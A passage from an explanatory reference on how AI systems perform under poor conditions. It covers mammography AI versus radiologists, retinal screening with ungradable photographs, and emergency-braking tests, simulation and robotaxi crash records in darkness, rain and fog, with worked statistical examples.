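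The Danish deficit may not apply to other systems or versions. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a second evaluation in the same region and period, found a much smaller gap. At matched sensitivity, the AI's specificity was 97.5% and the first readers' was 97.7%. At matched specificity, the two were comparable on every measure. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, which used a sample enriched with cancers, the AI's sensitivity was 68.3% and the first reader's was 68.6% when both had a specificity of 97.6%. Across these three results, AI performed on average either as well as a single radiologist or somewhat worse, but none of them isolates the effect of a poor operating condition.

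### Missing earlier images and unfamiliar scanners

Radiologists normally compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, but at her first screening there are none. The Google AI system that Kelly and colleagues tested used only the four current images. First screenings are therefore a natural test of what happens when only the radiologists lose information.

The researchers ran the AI on mammograms from 115,973 women in five British screening services. Overall, the AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first reader. Both sensitivities look low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers found at the next screening. When they counted only cancers detected at the original screening, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3%.

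In the 16,104 first screenings, the first reader recalled 11.8% of women and the AI recalled 7.1%. The AI also found slightly more cancers, 10.0 per 1,000 women compared with 9.2, though this could be due to chance. On return visits, when radiologists had earlier images, the AI still found more cancers but recalled more women than the radiologists did. This is good evidence that lacking earlier images hurts radiologists' performance more than the AI's. But women at their first screening are younger, so age may explain part of the difference.

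The AI had more trouble with changes in equipment. It recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner model, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer. Kelly and colleagues then ran the AI in two London services between November 2023 and February 2024, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold using images from about eight years earlier. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

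After about two weeks, the researchers adjusted the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. Its area under the ROC curve for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so the problem was mostly a shifted operating point rather than a loss of ability. The Danish study could not reveal this kind of failure because all its images came from one model of machine. Elhakim and colleagues also chose their thresholds using the same patients on whom they measured accuracy, whereas a hospital has to choose a threshold before it knows the results.

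Neither study provides much evidence about bad images. Kelly and colleagues excluded mammograms poor enough to need repeating, and Elhakim and colleagues left out 5.3% of examinations, some of which had inadequate image quality.

### The Swedish trial

A randomised trial can reduce verification bias, because the AI influences which women doctors investigate. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women who entered such a trial between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, the AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and helped them detect suspicious findings.

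Radiologists read the mammograms in both groups, so the trial compares radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. It does not measure the AI working alone. A good result could come from the AI's ability, from the way radiologists used its advice, or from the extra attention they could give to cases it flagged as high risk.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
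| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the 12% fall in interval cancers was not (95% confidence interval for the ratio, 0.65 to 1.18). The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, which it did. It can't establish that AI support prevented any.

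The rise in sensitivity is also harder to interpret than it looks, because sensitivity would have risen even if the interval cancer rate had not differed between the groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. With interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, sensitivity was 80.5% and about 74%, respectively. If the interval cancer rate had been 1.76 in both groups, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78%.

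Most of the improvement therefore comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 found at screening, and little from the 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so finding them early would be useful. Others might never have caused harm, and one round of screening isn't enough to tell the two groups apart.

The same review describes ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective study that compared AI with people more directly. AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading by two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). The review pools this study's result for one radiologist plus AI with results from the Swedish trial and a Korean one, but advises against using the pooled figure because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

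### Dense breasts

Breast density is a naturally occurring degraded condition. Dense tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide a tumour even when the image is technically perfect. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* attributes the higher rate of interval cancers in dense breasts partly to this masking and partly to a biological effect related to tumour growth rate. A fast-growing tumour may not have existed at the last screening, so the rise in interval cancers overstates how much density impairs the reading of images.

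In the Swedish trial, Gommers and colleagues found that AI support raised sensitivity consistently across levels of breast density. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that sensitivity in extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60.0% without, about 9 and 14 points below the respective groups' overall results. The estimate for extremely dense breasts must be quite imprecise, because the confidence intervals for the whole trial were already 8 to 9 points wide.

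*Screening mammography performance according to breast density* (Kwon, Chang and colleagues, 2024) provides a comparison with AI alone in a Korean cohort. It analysed the first digital mammograms of 89,855 women at two centres of one hospital. Lunit's software flagged any breast with a cancer score of 10% or more. The table uses the density categories radiologists had recorded.

| Breast density | Cancers | Sensitivity, radiologists | Sensitivity, AI | Specificity, radiologists | Specificity, AI |
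|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not dense | 18 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 86.5% | 96.1% |
| Heterogeneously dense | 66 | 75.8% | 63.6% | 77.9% | 93.6% |
| Extremely dense | 59 | 61.0% | 67.8% | 74.5% | 91.5% |

In extremely dense breasts, the AI had far fewer false alarms than the radiologists. Its sensitivity was also higher, but it found only 40 cancers to their 36, a difference that could easily be chance. In heterogeneously dense breasts, the intermediate category, the AI found 42 cancers and the radiologists found 50. It would be odd for a true advantage to reverse between neighbouring levels of density, so the small number of cancers more likely explains the pattern.

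The false alarm rates are much more certain, because they come from tens of thousands of healthy women. The radiologists' rate rose from 13.5% for non-dense breasts to 25.5% for extremely dense breasts, and the AI's rose from 3.9% to 8.5%. The AI's rate rose by fewer percentage points but a larger factor.

Kwon and colleagues did not match the operating points of the AI and the radiologists. Overall, the radiologists' reports counted as positive for 22.5% of women, compared with 7.1% for the AI. With a lower threshold, the AI might have caught more cancers in heterogeneously dense breasts but raised more false alarms. The study also counted "probably benign" reports as positive, although these often lead to an early repeat image rather than immediate tests, which makes the radiologists' specificity look worse. The radiologists again had fewer earlier images to consult, and their recall rate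 fell to 11.0% once the study included later mammograms.

The size of the degraded group depended on whether the radiologists or the AI software classified breast density. The radiologists classified 37,349 women as having extremely dense breasts, and the software classified 16,636. In the software's group, the AI's sensitivity was 75.0% and the radiologists' was 60.7%, but this group had just 28 cancers, so the difference was again four cancers.

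Kelly and colleagues found no notable difference between AI and the first reader by density in their British cohort. These studies show no sign that density generally harms AI's performance more than radiologists' performance. The Korean data support the claim that this AI raised fewer false alarms than these radiologists in dense breasts. It remains unclear whether AI alone finds more of the cancers in dense breasts.

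### Photographs that nobody can grade

People with diabetes can lose their sight to diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina. Screening services photograph the back of the eye to look for signs of it. Cataracts, small pupils and badly lit clinics can spoil these photographs, and many AI systems reject those they classify as unreadable.

In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported that when 11 clinics in Thailand began using the company's eye-screening software, it rejected about a fifth of the photographs, although it had performed well on images collected for research. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, evaluated a Google system after it had screened about 600,000 people. They asked ophthalmologists to grade a random sample of photographs from 4,537 patients at 45 sites. The ophthalmologists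 could not grade 13.1% for retinopathy, while the software could not grade 20.9% overall and 32.5% for patients over 60.

The system's accuracy depends heavily on how the analyst treats photographs that the software judged ungradable. The ophthalmologists identified 146 cases of severe retinopathy. The software rated four of them as only moderate, and its published sensitivity was 97.0%. Four misses give 97.0% only if the total was about 133, so the calculation must have excluded roughly 13 severe cases that the software judged ungradable.

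| Treatment of severe cases that the software could not grade | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Exclude them | 97.0% |
| Count them as missed | about 88% |
| Count every referral as a success | 100% |

The last figure is 100% because the service referred patients with moderate disease or an ungradable photograph as well as those with severe disease. This is reasonable for patient safety, provided that patients attend the appointment, but it leads to many referrals. The software's results would have triggered referrals for at least 1,621 of the 4,537 patients (36%), including 947 with ungradable photographs. A system that rejected every photograph would also reach 100% sensitivity by this measure, so the referral rate has to be reported alongside the sensitivity.

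Studies still commonly exclude ungradable images. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, researchers sorted photographs into three grades of quality and included only the top grade in the accuracy analysis. They left out photographs with mild blur if the centre of the retina was not clear enough. Their results apply to good photographs, so a clinic would need to know how many of its own would qualify.

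Excluding patients is especially misleading when two systems reject different numbers of them. *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* compares two retinal systems, IDx-DR and RetCAD, on the same 1,716 patients. IDx-DR required four photographs per patient and could not analyse the images of 438 people, or 25.5%. Counting those who lacked the required photographs, IDx-DR gave no result for a third of the patients. RetCAD scored all 1,618 patients who had any images, although it flagged at least one eye for exclusion in 120 of them. If accuracy were measured only on the patients each system accepted, the two figures would therefore describe different groups.

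An AI that grades more images is not necessarily better. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study in Indian public clinics, human graders called 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, while the AI rejected only 4. Of those 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, and the AI did not reject any eye with a cataract. It may have been able to read some of those photographs, or it may have given confident answers from photographs that barely showed the retina.

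The study can't distinguish these possibilities, because human graders set its reference standard by looking at the photographs. Researchers could get an independent answer by widening the pupil and taking another photograph, or by having an ophthalmologist examine the eye directly.

Head-to-head tests in national programmes are becoming more common. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) tested several systems in England's screening service. They found high sensitivity for medium-risk and high-risk disease, and equitable performance across population subgroups. This is useful evidence of fairness between patient groups, but a system can perform equally well on average for two groups and still do badly on blurred photographs from both.

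### What the guidelines ask for

STARD-AI, a checklist published in 2025, sets out what researchers should report about the accuracy of diagnostic AI. 18 of its items are new or modified from the 2015 STARD checklist, which already asked how researchers handled missing data and indeterminate results, and whether they analysed variation in accuracy. The changes cover the datasets, the AI, its evaluation, and algorithmic bias and fairness. STARD-AI makes exclusions easier to see but does not forbid them, so researchers can drop every blurred image and still comply if they report doing so.

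In *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets*, Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022) set out 15 principles for evaluating AI in screening, with advice from a task group of the UK National Screening Committee. They recommend selecting patients consecutively or at random, and using human readings from clinical practice instead of the laboratory. A breast screening test set should include images of varying technical quality and images from women with dense breasts, and should be large enough to test performance on uncommon findings. Where disease is rare, researchers can include every patient who has it and a random sample of those who don't.

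Researchers should also report the share of people whose images the AI could not analyse, and compare it with the rate of ungradable images the programme already accepts, which is 2% to 4% in British eye screening. The 20.9% in India is far higher, although the comparison is rough because the Indian clinics first tried to photograph patients without widening their pupils.

Chalkidou and colleagues also advise against removing cases on which human readers disagree, because these are often difficult. Brant and colleagues included only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus. This gave them a firmer reference standard but may have removed some of the hardest images.

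Studies that use stored images may also include too few poor ones, because when a technician retakes a bad picture, the archive may keep only the final version. Researchers then can't use the stored images to estimate how often an AI working at the moment of capture would receive poor ones. Clinics could fix this by saving the rejected images too, with the technician's reason for rejecting each one.

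## Track tests and simulation of automated driving in darkness, rain and fog

Image archives may leave out the worst cases, but on a test track researchers can create darkness, rain or fog and repeat the same encounter many times. Most of the tests described here examine automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. These systems are fitted to ordinary cars and are much simpler than a robotaxi's software, so their failure rates don't reliably predict how a robotaxi would perform.

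### What a track test controls

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring club AAA, describes a typical set-up. A car drives at 40 km/h (25 mph) along straight, dry asphalt while a robotic platform carries an adult-sized dummy across its path at walking pace. The researchers time the crossing so that the car will hit the dummy if nothing slows it. Night runs start about an hour after sunset, with low beams and no street lights. If the car's speed is off by more than 1.6 km/h, or it drifts more than 30 cm from the centre of the lane, they discard the run and repeat it. The driver releases the accelerator after a warning but never brakes or steers.

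Only the light or the dummy's clothing changes between sets of runs, so a large difference in results has a fairly clear cause. This control also limits the test to one narrow situation. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, said in Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) that carmakers do a great job of testing to the official standards, but that performance is worse outside them.

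Every run also includes a dummy pedestrian, so the test measures missed pedestrians but not needless braking. A car that braked for every shadow would still get a perfect score. Palao writes in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that the 2026 ratings from Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, emphasise acceptability in everyday driving as well as safety.

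### Braking for pedestrians at night

AAA tested four cars, with five runs in each condition. The table gives the number of runs in which the car avoided the dummy. The high-visibility outfit was a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, like those American road workers wear.

| | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
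| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

With the dummy in ordinary clothes, the cars hit it in 10% of daytime runs and 40% of night runs. The systems have improved a lot since AAA's 2019 test, when earlier versions of the same models hit the dummy in all 16 night runs. Night results with high-visibility clothing varied by car, although the overall figures barely changed. The Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five runs with that clothing, while the Malibu did better than it had with ordinary clothes.

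Five runs are too few to measure any one car's failure rate. The Camry avoided the dummy in all ten night runs, but a car that failed a quarter of the time would do the same about 6% of the time. How the cars compare also depends on the outcome measured. With the dummy in ordinary clothes at night, the Accord avoided one more collision than the Malibu, but their average impact speeds were close, at about 19 and 21 km/h, counting an avoided collision as zero.

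*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the insurers' institute IIHS, reports similar differences between cars. Researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a dummy in four outfits, on an unlit road and with two levels of added lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it once. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed when the dummy had reflective strips on its limbs and joints, even with the lighting that federal guidance recommends for crosswalks.

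The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's regular night test, which supports Brannon's point about performance outside the standards. IIHS runs that test in light no brighter than a full moon and scores the average speed reduction over five runs, according to its article *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*.

Reflective strips make some machines perform worse, though they help human drivers. David Kidd, who wrote the IIHS study, explains that drivers quickly recognise moving strips on the joints as a person walking. More light did not reliably help the machines either. When the dummy wore white, the CR-V cut its speed by 95% under moderate lighting but only 62% under brighter lighting.

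The German motoring club ADAC tested six cars in the dark in October 2026. According to mobiFlip's *ADAC-Studie* (2026), all six detected an adult in an ordinary safety vest in time and avoided a collision. The club's press release, *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026), reports failures with reflective work clothes and children's clothes. In these cases, according to ntv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (2026), the cars reacted too late or not at all. A good result with one reflective garment therefore doesn't show that a system can cope with another.

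### Making rain and fog

Rain can blur the view through a windscreen, hide distant objects and make the road slippery, and a test may reproduce only one of these effects. In a 2021 study, AAA sprayed water over the windscreens of cars as they approached a stopped vehicle. The cars hit the vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. The spray obscured the view of a camera behind the glass, but it did not fill the air ahead with rain or wet the road as a storm would.

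A weather hall can also put rain and fog between the car and its target. Avto-magazin's *Megla in dež razkrivata nevarno slabost sodobnih avtomobilov* (2026) reports that ADAC tested six cars in reduced visibility. *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, by 4activeSystems, the company that supplied the targets, describes runs at 30 km/h towards a stationary car and a crossing pedestrian. In dense fog, many of the cars failed to detect these targets reliably. The Mercedes CLA performed well even in dense fog and darkness, which shows that the task was possible in fog this thick, at least at 30 km/h.

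Official ratings are beginning to include degraded conditions. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), the July version of its test protocol, specifies the track, weather, surroundings and targets. Euro NCAP has also added "robustness layers", variations on the basic tests. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* lists rain, fog, dirt, ice, darkness at 1 lux and glare from the sun or headlights among them.

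None of these tests had a human driver try to avoid the same dummy. They measure how much performance a system loses in darkness or fog, but not whether it does better or worse than a person would. AAA's cars hit the dummy in 40% of night runs, and an attentive driver might have hit it more or less often.

### Putting a human driver into the test

It is hard to test people on the same course because a driver who has encountered the dummy once will expect it on the next run. Researchers would need a new driver who didn't know what was coming for almost every run. A driving simulator is safer, but a screen may not reproduce how little a person sees by headlight. Researchers therefore often use a driver model, a set of rules for when a person would react and how hard they would brake.

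UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, uses a model of a "competent and careful human driver" to help decide which collisions an automated car should be able to prevent. Countries adopted the regulation in 2020 for speeds up to 60 km/h and raised the limit to 130 km/h in 2022. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (about 7.6 metres per second squared).

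Those braking figures assume a dry road, with a friction of 1.0. The regulation requires the automated car to adapt its speed to bad weather, but the braking model doesn't include a choice of speed. The UN forum for vehicle rules scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving. Drafts also used the competent and careful driver as the benchmark. That could include a driver who slows down in fog, but a test needs a figure for how much the driver slows down.

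Waymo's model of an alert driver, called NIEON (short for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict"), has no fixed delay of this kind. In 2022, Waymo published simulations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. When another road user started the conflict, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75%. However, even an alert driver may not be able to see a pedestrian in the dark. If researchers give the model the pedestrian's true position from the start, it can react before a human driver could see the pedestrian.

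In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan used human data to grade the difficulty of each test. They calculated how hard a car would have to brake to avoid each collision and compared this with recorded human braking. A high-risk case requires harder braking than people used in 99% of comparable events. They classify any case that would require harder braking than anyone in the data achieved as infeasible and leave it out.

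Researchers ran these tests in simulation on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, which passed 6 of 14 scenarios. It collided in 79% of runs in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. On a physical track, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases the researchers tried, which covered two scenarios. The grading would need to change for rain. Braking that is difficult on a dry road can be impossible on a wet one, so with unchanged grading a car could fail a test that no driver could have passed.

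### A stopping-distance example

The distance a car needs to stop is

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before full braking and a the deceleration. The UN model driver's delay is 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15 seconds, plus about 0.3 seconds to allow for the gradual build-up of braking, or 1.45 seconds in total. Suppose an automated car needs only 0.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. At 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), the driver needs 42.5 metres to stop and the automated car needs 26.6.

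Suppose a driver and a sensor would both detect a pedestrian at 100 metres in daylight, but on an unlit road the driver does so at 35 metres and the sensor at 30. These distances and the wet-road deceleration of 0.5 g are invented.

| | Pedestrian seen at | Distance needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, driver at 60 km/h | 100 m | 42.5 m | Stops |
| Day, automated car at 60 km/h | 100 m | 26.6 m | Stops |
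| Night, driver at 60 km/h | 35 m | 42.5 m | Hits at 38 km/h |
| Night, automated car at 60 km/h | 30 m | 26.6 m | Stops |
| Night, driver at 50 km/h | 35 m | 32.8 m | Stops |
| Wet night, driver at 60 km/h | 35 m | 52.5 m | Hits at 47 km/h |
| Wet night, automated car at 60 km/h | 30 m | 36.6 m | Hits at 29 km/h |

In this example, darkness reduces the sensor's detection range by a slightly larger share than the driver's, but the automated car still does better at 60 km/h because it reacts sooner. Comparing only detection distances would have wrongly favored the driver.

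The result also depends on which parts of the human model the researchers degrade. If they shorten the sensor's range but leave the model driver's at 100 metres, the model driver stops 57 metres short, while a real driver with the same reactions would hit the pedestrian. This biases the comparison against the machine, as does giving the model driver dry-road friction on a wet road.

The opposite bias can arise if researchers shorten both ranges but keep the human at 60 km/h. A careful driver who slowed to 50 km/h would have stopped in time. Many real drivers would not slow down that much, so the right speed depends on whether the automated car is being compared with a careful driver or with the people who currently use the road. Researchers can avoid choosing a single speed by calculating the highest speed at which the driver and the automated car can each stop within the distance they can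 see. On the dry road at night, this is about 52 km/h for the driver and 64 km/h for the automated car.

AAA's test needs a figure for human drivers before it can rank cars against people, and the same arithmetic can help define one. At 40 km/h, the UN model driver needs about 24 metres to stop. The dummy starts walking about 3.6 seconds before impact, when the car is about 40 metres away. The model driver would therefore have to notice the dummy within about 1.4 seconds of its first step to stop in time. Researchers can get the human figure by measuring how often real drivers notice it that quickly with low beams on an unlit road.

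### Simulated crash rates

A track test covers one encounter, but a crash rate depends on how often each kind of encounter occurs. Estimating it by ordinary simulation is slow because crashes are so rare. The Michigan team instead makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects for this, a method called importance sampling. Part I of their study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives each simulated trip x the weight

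W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

where P(x) is the probability of the trip in normal traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. The estimated crash rate is the average, over all trips, of the weight multiplied by 1 if the trip ended in a crash and 0 if it did not.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one in every 10,000 one-mile trips, and an automated car crashes in 2% of cut-ins and at no other time. Its true rate is two crashes per million miles. If the simulation produces a cut-in on half of all trips, 10,000 trips will contain about 5,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000, which is also two per million. Ordinary simulation would have produced about two crashes in a million trips, far too few for a precise estimate. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) report in *TeraSim*, a paper on their simulator, that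 such methods estimate crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

In about 3,500 simulated laps of a test track, Autoware.Universe crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times the average human rate of 3.00 per million miles in Michigan crash data. The laps took place in daytime and in sunny or cloudy weather, while the human rate apparently covers all weather and light conditions. The software also received the exact positions of other road users, so it could not overlook anyone. Both differences should have helped the software, so they don't undermine the finding that it did far worse than human drivers. If a system's crash rate were close to the human rate, however, such differences could easily determine which appeared safer.

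To estimate a crash rate in rain or fog, the simulation would have to degrade the software's input as real weather does. Sun and colleagues treat weather as a setting that can alter visibility and the road surface. Besides fog that looks convincing, the simulation would need radar, laser and camera data that each show the right errors, including rare ones such as a false reading from a truck's spray. The tyres would also need realistic grip. Weighting the results can't account for a failure that the simulator can't produce.

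Other road users in the simulation would also have to behave as they do in bad weather. In the cut-in example, suppose cut-ins are twice as common in rain because drivers see each other late. The true rate would be four crashes per million miles, but a simulation using dry-weather traffic would still give two. Simulating more trips would reduce the random error in that estimate but would not bring it closer to four.

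Oversampling could also concentrate on the wrong events. Liu and colleagues use a model of human driving, rather than the automated car being tested, to select dangerous moments. A stopped car ahead may pose almost no danger to that model in clear weather, but it could be the main danger to a car relying on a camera in fog. The estimate could still be right on average, but it would need many more simulated trips to become precise if the simulation rarely produces the events that cause the failures.

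To check their simulator, the researchers compared its crash rate for human-driven traffic, 2.93 per million miles, with the real rate of 3.00. They had already tuned the simulated drivers' mistakes to match crash records, so the close agreement is partly a result of that tuning. The comparison also tests only the overall rate. If rain makes up a small share of driving, a simulator could be badly wrong about rain and still match the total. Testing the simulator properly for rain would require human crash rates for rain alone and measurements of the speeds and gaps that drivers keep in it.

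## Crash records from public roads

Public roads have real rain and traffic, which a simulator can only imitate, and people drive on the same streets as the automated cars. Police and companies note the light and the road surface when a car crashes, but nobody publishes how many miles were driven safely in the same conditions. Most disputes over crash records are about how to make up for that missing data.

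### What counts as a crash

Teoh and colleagues, whose figures opened this reference, chose which crashes to count instead of relying on Waymo's judgement. They started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with the American road safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, had a person driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name.

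Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 372 of these incidents. The answer was "yes" for 25, "maybe" for 39 and "no" for the rest. The researchers counted the "yes" and "maybe" incidents, which gives 64 crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles. The figures for Waymo and for human drivers both exclude freeways.

| Incidents counted | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Ratio to the human rate of 4.06 |
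|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only (25) | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (64) | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| All, however minor (372) | 7.4 | 1.8 |

The last row is not a fair comparison, because people rarely report a scraped bumper to the police. Including the "maybe" cases was cautious, because it raised Waymo's rate. The rate ratio of 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40, which accounts for chance variation but not for the choice of threshold.

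### Darkness and wet roads

The dark accounted for 40.6% of Waymo's crashes and 26.7% of people's. The rate ratio in the dark also depends on how much each side drove in the dark:

rate ratio in the dark = 0.32 × (40.6 / 26.7) × (people's dark share of miles / Waymo's dark share of miles)

The first two terms multiply to about 0.48. The last term is unknown, so the table shows results for four possible values of Waymo's share of driving in the dark, assuming that the share for people is 25%.

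| Waymo's share of miles in the dark | Rate ratio, dark | Rate ratio, light |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| 25% | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Waymo's fleet would match the human crash rate in the dark only if people did about twice as large a share of their driving in the dark as the fleet does. That is unlikely, because the fleet drives so much overnight. Chance doesn't change this much, since with equal shares the interval around 0.48 runs from about 0.31 to 0.70. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that the fleet crashes less in the dark than the people now on the road.

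It is much weaker evidence about whether darkness narrows the fleet's lead. If Waymo and human drivers had the same share of their miles in the dark, the lead would be smaller in the dark than in the light. If half of Waymo's miles were in the dark, the lead would be larger there. The "dark" category also includes well-lit city streets, and Teoh and colleagues grouped dawn and dusk with daylight.

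Wet roads accounted for 3.1% of Waymo's crashes and 4.9% of human drivers' crashes. If both did the same share of their driving on wet roads, the same formula gives a rate ratio of about 0.20. People driving Waymo's mileage would then have had about ten wet-road crashes, compared with Waymo's two. This ratio is imprecise because Waymo had so few wet-road crashes. The interval runs from 0.02 to 0.72, and one more crash would have raised the estimate to 0.30.

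Waymo may well have done a smaller share of its driving on wet roads than people did. Phoenix, a desert city, accounted for 56% of its miles but 43% of people's, and the company can suspend service in storms. If the fleet's wet share was half of people's, the estimate would double to 0.40 and the top of the interval would rise to about 1.4, so the two crashes would be too few to rule out a higher rate than people's. A wet surface is also a poor measure of bad weather, because a street can still be damp an hour after a shower ends.

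### A matched study of dusk and rain

The best-known claim that automated cars do worse in poor light comes from a study without mileage data. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 548 Californian crashes of vehicles with high automation, mostly from test fleets and robotaxi services, with crashes of human-driven cars. It matched each of the 548 crashes to five crashes of human-driven cars at the same place or a similar one nearby, on the same type of road and day of the week, and at the same time of day.

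Abdel-Aty and Ding then used logistic regression to see which features distinguished the automated crashes from the human ones. The regression gives an odds ratio for each feature. For dawn or dusk, this is the odds that an automated crash happened at those times, divided by the odds that a human crash did. The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79) and 0.335 for rain (0.195 to 0.577).

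The figure of 5.25 does not mean that automated cars crash about five times as often as people at dusk, and the invented example below shows why. In it, people and an automated fleet each drive 100 million miles, 10 million of them at dusk.

| | Crashes at dusk | Other crashes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 360 |
| Automated fleet | 42 | 72 |

The odds ratio is (42 / 72) / (40 / 360) = 5.25, yet the fleet has almost the same number of dusk crashes as people do. The ratio is high because the fleet has far fewer crashes than people do at other times. If the fleet had ten times as many crashes in both columns, it would be far more dangerous than people, and the odds ratio would still be 5.25.

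In general, the number of crashes in a condition is the crash rate there multiplied by the miles driven there. Substituting this for each of the four counts gives

odds ratio = (rate ratio at dusk / rate ratio otherwise) × exposure ratio

where the exposure ratio is the fleet's dusk miles divided by its other miles, over the same fraction for people. In the table, the exposure ratio is 1 and the rate ratio otherwise is 72/360 = 0.2, close to Waymo's recent results for injury crashes. The rate ratio at dusk is then 5.25 × 0.2 = 1.05, or near parity. The study's confidence interval would allow anything from half the human rate to about twice it.

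The rate ratio at dusk depends heavily on the assumptions. It would be 0.53 if the fleet did twice as much of its driving at dusk as people, relative to other times, and 5.25 only if the fleet crashed exactly as often as people at other times and had the same mix of exposure. The rain result is just as uncertain. A fleet with the same advantage over people in wet and dry weather would get an odds ratio of 0.335 if it did about a third as much of its driving in the rain as people do, relative to dry weather.

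Matching on time of day removes some differences in exposure but makes the dusk result harder to interpret. At six in the evening, California is dark in December and in full daylight in June. Whether a crash at a given clock time happened at dusk therefore depends largely on the season, which is not a matching factor. A fleet that did more of its driving in the months when dusk fell at that hour would have a higher odds ratio even if its cameras worked perfectly.

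The unmatched data point the other way. The table uses figures from the supplement that Abdel-Aty and Ding published with the study.

| | At dawn or dusk | In rain |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,100 crashes with automation or driver assistance | 3.5% | 11.2% |
| The 548 automated crashes in the matched analysis | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| About 35,000 human crashes | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Matched odds ratio | 5.25 | 0.335 |

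In the wider sample, dusk is less common among automated crashes than human ones, and rain is more common. The rain result reverses in the matched analysis because that analysis excludes ordinary cars with driver assistance. These make up nearly half the wider sample, and people use them in different places and weather.

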